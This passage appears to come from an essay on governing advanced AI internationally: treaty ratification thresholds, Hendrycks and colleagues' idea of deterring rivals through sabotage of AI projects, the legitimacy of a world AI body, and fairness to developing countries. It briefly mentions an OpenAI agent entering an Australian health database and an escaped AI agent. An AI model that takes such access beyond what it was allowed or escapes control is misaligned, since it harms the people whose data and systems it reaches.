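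A powerful state can keep a treaty from taking effect if the treaty requires that state's ratification. The 1996 nuclear test ban can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. Thirty years later it still isn't in force, and the United States and China are among the states that haven't ratified it. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, however, and detected all of North Korea's tests. AI negotiators could similarly arrange for states to start exchanging incident reports before the limits on development take effect.

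The Kyoto Protocol on climate required ratification by countries with a set share of emissions, instead of by every country on a list. To take effect, it needed 55 countries, including industrialised ones that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced 36%, refused to ratify. The remaining 64% was enough, but only if Russia, with 17%, joined. Russia delayed ratifying until late 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The rule prevented an American veto but let Russia ask for something in return for ratifying.

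For an AI treaty, the obvious threshold for entry into force would be a share of compute. Epoch AI's 2025 estimates put the United States at about 75%, China at 15% and everyone else at 10%. A threshold of 80% would require the United States but not China, so the United States could be bound while its main rival was free. A threshold above 85% would require both, which would give each a veto. Middle powers can easily draft such a treaty and sign it first, but they can't bring it into force on their own.

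### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think treaties without the threat of force will fail, because armed forces want many of the abilities that a treaty would ban. They expect rival states to restrain one another through the threat of sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to dominating the world with AI, or to losing control of it, the others would sabotage its project. Knowing this, no state would try to dominate the others. They argue that this situation already exists and needs no lengthy negotiations.

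The attacks could escalate in stages. A state might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges. It could move on to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a developer could protect itself, because burying a large data centre would take several extra years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still recruit its staff. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on chip supply chains to the possible steps.

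The threat to attack a rival's AI project could work against the United States and China without their consent, and they could use it against each other without an international body. It could also lead to a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce that danger by explaining in advance how they would respond, building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. They also think a state could use the threat to obtain inspections, since a rival would rather show that its project is harmless than have it attacked.

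Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that this kind of deterrence has an observability problem. States might not see a dangerous project in time, or might attack a harmless one. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects, one of them dangerous, and its rival's spies judge each project correctly 90% of the time. On average, the spies would flag 2.8 projects as dangerous, and 1.9 of those would be harmless. If the rival attacked every flagged project, about two thirds of its attacks would be mistakes.

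David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a related objection about timing. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that takes over AI research and improves itself very quickly. Abecassis argued that rivals who wait until this has clearly begun may be too late, so he favoured acting on earlier and more visible signs. But acting earlier would mean acting against more ordinary projects, and a state would be less likely to risk war over them.

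Hendrycks and colleagues say a moratorium would fail partly because states couldn't verify it, yet sabotage also requires states to know what their rivals are building. Spies who can learn enough to choose a target can probably learn enough to catch some violations of a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues argue more convincingly that a treaty also needs a credible punishment. Sabotage could provide one, as it does in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

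Deterrence would protect humanity only when what a rival feared was also a danger to everyone. A government might attack a careful project because it was about to succeed, and ignore a careless one in a friendly country. Secretly corrupting a model during training could make it less predictable. Two states that feared each other's attacks might still build riskier systems every year, as long as neither got far enough ahead to provoke an attack.

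### Which levers need no permission?

The table shows what other countries could do if neither leading state agreed to take part.

| Lever | Could others use it alone? | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Certified markets | Yes, if enough large markets hold together | Safer products abroad, but little control over private models |
| Chip supply | In principle, at great cost to Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Slower growth in compute |
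| Shared benefits | Partly, with much less to share | More members among smaller states |
| Middle-power coalition | Yes | Common tests and some pressure on companies |
| Conditional treaty | They could draft and sign it | Nothing binding until the rivals join |
| Sabotage | Only states with strong cyber or military forces | Delay, with a risk of war |

The coalition looks like the best place to start because it costs little and would produce tests and trained staff that would be useful whatever the United States and China did later. Its members would need to fund it without relying on lasting American or Chinese contributions.

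Most of these levers would become much stronger if one of the two leading states supported them. American companies would find it hard to give up a market that included China, and American backing would make chip controls far more effective. But the state under pressure would then see the body as its rival's weapon, and might well be right. The other members could make that less likely by first applying the same limits to the state that joined, with inspectors on its territory. Only then would they use its market or its chips against the other state.

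## Who may speak for humanity?

Nobody has a mandate to speak for humanity. No election covers the whole world, the UN represents governments, and AI companies answer mainly to their owners. Supporters of an international AI body therefore need the more modest argument that people should have some say over dangers that foreign governments and companies create for them. That argument is hard to dismiss, but it justifies a more limited body than some supporters want.

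### Duties to outsiders

The law professor Eyal Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, compared the world to a crowded high-rise shared by two hundred families, none of whom can move out. In such a building, a family that thinks only of itself can do its neighbours a lot of harm. He concluded that a government is a trustee, meaning someone who manages things on behalf of others, for humanity as well as for its own citizens. He gave three reasons in a summary of the article, *AJIL Symposium* (Benvenisti, 2013):

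- People can't run their own lives if foreigners decide much of what happens to them.
- Everyone has equal moral worth, so a government must be able to justify treating foreigners differently.
- The earth belongs to everyone, so a state owes others an explanation for keeping part of it to itself.

The first reason fits AI best, while the third has little to do with software. Benvenisti deliberately draws only small duties from these reasons. Governments should consider foreigners' interests, give the people they affect a voice, and accommodate them when this requires no sacrifice. In a catastrophe, governments might have to make some sacrifice. They may still favour their own citizens.

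Giving even a small weight to foreign deaths greatly lowers the risk a country would accept. In the earlier example, a country that counted only its own dead accepted a risk of up to 1 in 800, while a body that counted everyone accepted up to 1 in 80,000. If the country counted a foreign death as a tenth of a domestic one, its limit would be about 1 in 8,700.

But the duties Benvenisti describes fall on national governments, not a world regulator, and he warns against transferring authority to global institutions too quickly. An American agency could meet many of these duties by asking Australians to comment on its rules for AI tests and publishing a reply. To use his argument to justify an international body, its supporters have to show that governments won't meet these duties unless outsiders check.

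### What international law recognises

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' duties over climate change, which used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in discussing fairness between generations, according to the abstract of a later Benvenisti essay (International Law Reporter, *Benvenisti*, 2026). The Court found that existing law requires states to prevent foreseeable climate harm, partly by regulating private companies (Winzer and Adolph, *What the ICJ’s historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice*, 2025). A lawyer could argue by analogy that a state must supervise AI developers whose systems may cause harm abroad. But the Court could rely on decades of climate research, and its opinion is neither binding nor enforceable (Gamboa, Munda and colleagues, 2025).

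Two older legal ideas also refer to humanity. One is the common heritage of mankind. In 1967, Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, urged the UN General Assembly to apply it to the deep seabed, so that no state would own the seabed and all would share the benefits, as Egede and Charles recount in *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction*. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the principle but limited it to minerals, which *The Common Heritage of Mankind*, published in The Wealth of the Commons, calls "a few rocks".

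Rich countries still objected to the mining rules, so in 1994 governments agreed to drop the compulsory transfer of mining technology, among other concessions. The Policy Center for the New South partly blames the concessions on divisions among the developing countries. The United States never joined the convention despite these concessions, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters.

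Common heritage would be even harder to apply to AI than to the deep seabed, which nobody owned when Pardo spoke, because companies already own the leading models. The idea has some moral appeal, since people all over the world wrote the text that those models learned from, but no government with a frontier developer is likely to hand the models over.

A common concern of humankind is a weaker idea that doesn't affect ownership. It gives other states a legitimate interest in something even when it happens inside one country's borders. The 1992 climate convention describes climate change this way. The label would suit AI better, because a government couldn't dismiss questions about its data centres as interference. But it doesn't specify what anyone must do. Conservationists proposed common concern as a principle for the treaty on life in the high seas, but Sarah Lothian, a specialist in ocean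 law, found that it had attracted little interest.

### Answering to nobody in particular

The democratic objection is that a global regulator, unlike an elected government, would not answer to any particular electorate. The political scientist Robert Dahl described the dilemma that larger institutions can deal with larger problems but leave each citizen less influence. To change an AI body's decision, an American would have to help elect a new president, who would then have to persuade a board of other governments. Many of those governments don't hold free elections, so their citizens would have no influence even at the first step.

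Defenders of global rules reply that national democracy also leaves people out. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued that everyone a decision might possibly affect should have a say in it. Taken literally, this would give everyone a vote on nearly everything. Nancy Fraser proposed including only people who are subject to the same system of rules. Under Goodin's proposal, the Australians whose health database an OpenAI agent entered would clearly have a say in American rules for testing AI. It's debatable whether they would under Fraser's, because those rules don't govern what Australians do.

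AI companies currently make many of these decisions, which is less democratic than settling them through national or global laws. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Security Council that governments accountable to their people must shape them, not "labs in San Francisco alone", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His point supports national laws as much as global ones. In September, Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI, as Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. A treaty would have some democratic backing if parliaments ratified it. But voters can repeal a national law after one election, while changing a treaty would usually require other countries' consent.

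### The danger of a world ruler

Immanuel Kant wanted to end war but opposed a world monarchy. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would turn into a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a league of free states with no power to coerce its members. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, expressed a related fear at the UN in September, saying that control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". People also couldn't escape a bad world government by moving abroad, as they sometimes can with a national one.

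In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the opposite danger. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and asked what would happen if humanity drew a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, if anyone could build a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials, a few people probably would. Bostrom argued that preventing this would require extremely effective policing and global governance. He suggested that survival in such a world might require everyone to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, but acknowledged that this could help a tyranny stay in power.

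Whether an international AI body is worth having depends on how much it would lower the risk of catastrophe and how likely it is to produce a lasting tyranny. Suppose it would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 4%. If a lasting tyranny is half as bad as a catastrophe, the body is worth having as long as its chance of producing one is below 12%, or below 6% if the two are equally bad. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but the body's design can lower the chance of tyranny.

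An inspectorate is safer than a joint laboratory in this respect, because it wouldn't own the technology it was guarding against. The IAEA has no nuclear weapons, but the single world laboratory that some researchers propose would own the most powerful AI. Even an inspectorate might not stay small, because better training methods could make it possible to build dangerous AI on smaller machines, and inspections could then spread from large data centres towards home computers. The inspectorate's founders could require a new treaty before it checked sites below a certain size. That would protect privacy, but it could leave dangerous projects unchecked.

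Namibia's history is a reason to distrust anyone who claims to act for humanity. In 1920, the League of Nations put South Africa in charge of the territory as a "sacred trust of civilisation", and South Africa later imposed apartheid there. When Ethiopia and Liberia sued, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1966 that they had no right to enforce the trust. Namibia became independent only in 1990.

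Benvenisti answers that his kind of trusteeship limits powerful states instead of authorising them to intervene, because it gives foreigners a voice in a government's decisions. An AI body that only collected complaints and published findings could use this defence, but one that ordered other countries' projects to stop would need a stronger one.

### Whose safety, and at whose expense?

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future to "paranoia". India insisted on each nation's right to develop its own models. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, saw bad governance as a danger too, because it could leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere, according to The Straits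 Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

The nuclear treaty shows why they worry. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members, which India's Jaswant Singh called "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. A ceiling on AI training could be unequal in a similar way. It would apply equally to every country on paper, but those that had already trained models above the ceiling might keep them.

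But these governments have their own reasons to want safety. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. An escaped AI agent could therefore do more damage in low-income countries, which had the least to do with building it.

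Limits on frontier AI also wouldn't remove most of AI's benefits. The World Bank said in August that AI could give developing countries a century of progress in a decade, but only if they quickly closed gaps in power, connectivity and skills. A clinic without reliable electricity, for example, gains little from a better model. The IMF expects AI to add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years in the right conditions.

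But the promised help is small. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that Guterres's proposed fund aims for about $3 billion in initial pledges and that the summit's declaration named no donors. Four American technology companies together spent about that much on capital projects every three days in 2025. Poorer countries could ask for some of the money before they accept any limits, much as the ozone treaty tied developing countries' compliance to financial help.

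The conflict between safety and sharing is harder to avoid when a system is both very useful and dangerous. Suppose a medical model would prevent 50,000 deaths a year, mostly in poorer countries, and safety tests would delay it by six months. The delay would lead to 25,000 deaths. If the tests removed a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, they would save 80,000 lives on average. They would break even at a risk of about 1 in 320,000, so even a tiny risk can justify them. But the people who died waiting would mostly be poor, while the added safety would benefit everyone. Rich countries could reasonably owe poorer ones something in return, such as free use of the model once it passed.

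A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can cut a country off from it, but nobody can recall a model once a country has downloaded it. The switch that Barbados's Mia Mottley wants would let a buyer stop using a foreign model, but buyers also need protection against being cut off. An AI body could require a developer to show a safety reason before cutting anyone off.

### What a central body can't know

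Kratsios told the Security Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." An AI body could hire better experts, but a central regulator's mistakes would still apply everywhere. In 1957, a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug agency, refused to approve it without better evidence, so very few American children were harmed. With a single world regulator, children in every country would have depended on the same decision.

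The argument works differently when harm crosses borders. Suppose each country's regulator has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving something dangerous. A wrongly approved drug mainly harms people in the country that approved it, but a single country's mistake about a dangerous AI system could harm everyone.

| Who must approve the system | Chance that a dangerous system gets through |
|---|---|
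| Any one of ten national regulators | 65% |
| Either of two national regulators | 19% |
| One world body | 10% |
| Both of two independent panels | 1% |

Two panels would also make it harder to release safe systems. If each independently blocked 10% of them by mistake, together they would block 19%. The benefit of a second panel would shrink if both relied on the same company's data, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

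A world body would know much less about local problems than individual countries do. According to allAfrica (2026), AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African and Caribbean languages, and the UN's scientific panel recommends that countries run tests in their own languages. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres doesn't want a one-size-fits-all approach, but does want countries to use comparable assessments and common terms. This seems sensible for most uses of AI, with the world body deciding only where one country's mistake could endanger the rest.

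### Four men at the Security Council

The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that France, which held the Council's presidency in September, had lined up four outside speakers for the meeting on 23 September. Three ran or had co-founded AI companies: Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. IPS Journal complained that, apart from member states' representatives, the speakers included no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society. Its account leaves out the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. It suggested Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Inviting Ressa, a woman from the Philippines, would have addressed more than one of the complaints.

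The organisers' choice was defensible, because the companies knew most about the Hugging Face break-in and developing countries could speak through their governments. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the same meeting that developing countries shouldn't merely receive standards they had little part in shaping.

But the people who describe a problem influence which solutions others consider. The executives asked for common tests and incident reports. The next day, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, went further in *Statement*. He called for licences before companies develop a system, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause serious harm, and a halt to AI that improves itself. IPS Journal objected that the briefing left out AI's effects on jobs and inequality. The Council's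 mandate partly explains this omission, but not everyone ranks the dangers as the Council does. Guterres, for example, had recently named runaway AI, climate change and deepening inequality together as existential threats, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

Inviting civil society wouldn't settle who represents humanity either. Nobody elected Aguirre, and his institute is based in the United States. The United Nations announced that one or more civil society representatives would probably speak at a December 2024 Council briefing on AI. The outside speakers were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford.

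### People who don't exist yet

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent future generations from existing, so whoever decides how far ahead the body looks largely decides how much risk it allows. In the earlier example, a body that counted every living person equally would allow the system at any risk below 1 in 80,000. If it also counted the 13 billion or so people likely to be born in the next century, the limit would be 1 in 210,000. If it counted 8 trillion future people, the limit would be 1 in 80 million, which is close to a ban. The system might also save future lives, which would loosen the limit.

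Some philosophers also doubt that failing to create people harms them. Nobody can ask future people what they want, so anyone can claim to speak for them. A government could say future people need protection from AI, and a company could say they need the cures AI will discover.

Lawmakers have still tried to represent future generations. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about states' duties to "present and future generations", according to the United Nations' *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 but let the post lapse in 2006. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, with the power to advise and criticise public bodies but not to overrule them.

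A representative of future people on an AI body could stick to claims that are hard to dispute. Future people would almost certainly not want to inherit a ruined world, and they would want to be able to change decisions made before they were born. The representative could therefore ask for a delay before any irreversible step, such as releasing a dangerous model for download, and leave other trade-offs to people alive today.

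### Making the body answer for itself

Each way of choosing the body's decision-makers favours different people.

| | Share of world population | Share of votes with one per state | Likely members in a lottery of 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 18% | 0.5% | 18 |
| Africa's 54 states | 19% | 28% | 19 |
| United States | 4% | 0.5% | 4 |
| Barbados | 0.003% | 0.5% | Almost always none |

Regional seats are a compromise between giving every state an equal say and weighting states by population. Each region would have a fixed number of seats on the board and choose who filled them. But countries in the same region may disagree about AI. Argentina and Barbados belong to the same regional group at the UN, but Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposes regulating AI in advance, while Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants rules that every state has helped to shape. Governments would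 also have to decide which officials to send. According to IPS Journal, banking regulators cooperate well in the Basel Committee because they have similar responsibilities at home, whereas few countries have an AI ministry.

A citizens' assembly would bring in people no government chose. Ireland's assembly had 99 randomly selected members, who heard from experts and recommended legalising abortion. Voters agreed in a 2018 referendum, with 66% in favour. In 2021, organisers chose 100 people by lottery for a global assembly on climate change, but it had no formal power. An AI assembly would do better with a narrow question, such as how much risk to accept for a given benefit, and the right to a public answer from the board. A global lottery for 100 places would select a Barbadian only about once in 300 assemblies, so an assembly couldn't replace regional seats.

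Publishing the reasons for a decision helps people who have no seat on the body that made it, provided that someone independent hears their objections. In 2001, the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and governments froze his assets. He couldn't see the evidence. In 2008, the EU's highest court struck down the European measures against him because they violated his rights, including his right to a hearing. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. An AI body should have such a reviewer from the start, for companies that it restricts and for people who think it has ignored a danger. The reviewer would need to see secret evidence.

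Finally, the body's powers could expire unless members renewed them. This would answer some of Kant's worry, but it would give opponents regular opportunities to close the body. If members had an 80% chance of renewing it at each five-year vote, it would have a 41% chance of surviving four votes. It would be safer to let only its most intrusive powers expire, such as entering sites or suspending models, and make its right to investigate and publish permanent. Renewal should need a majority from several regions rather than the consent of every great power. Otherwise, one of them could end inspections just as inspectors were about to enter its data centres.
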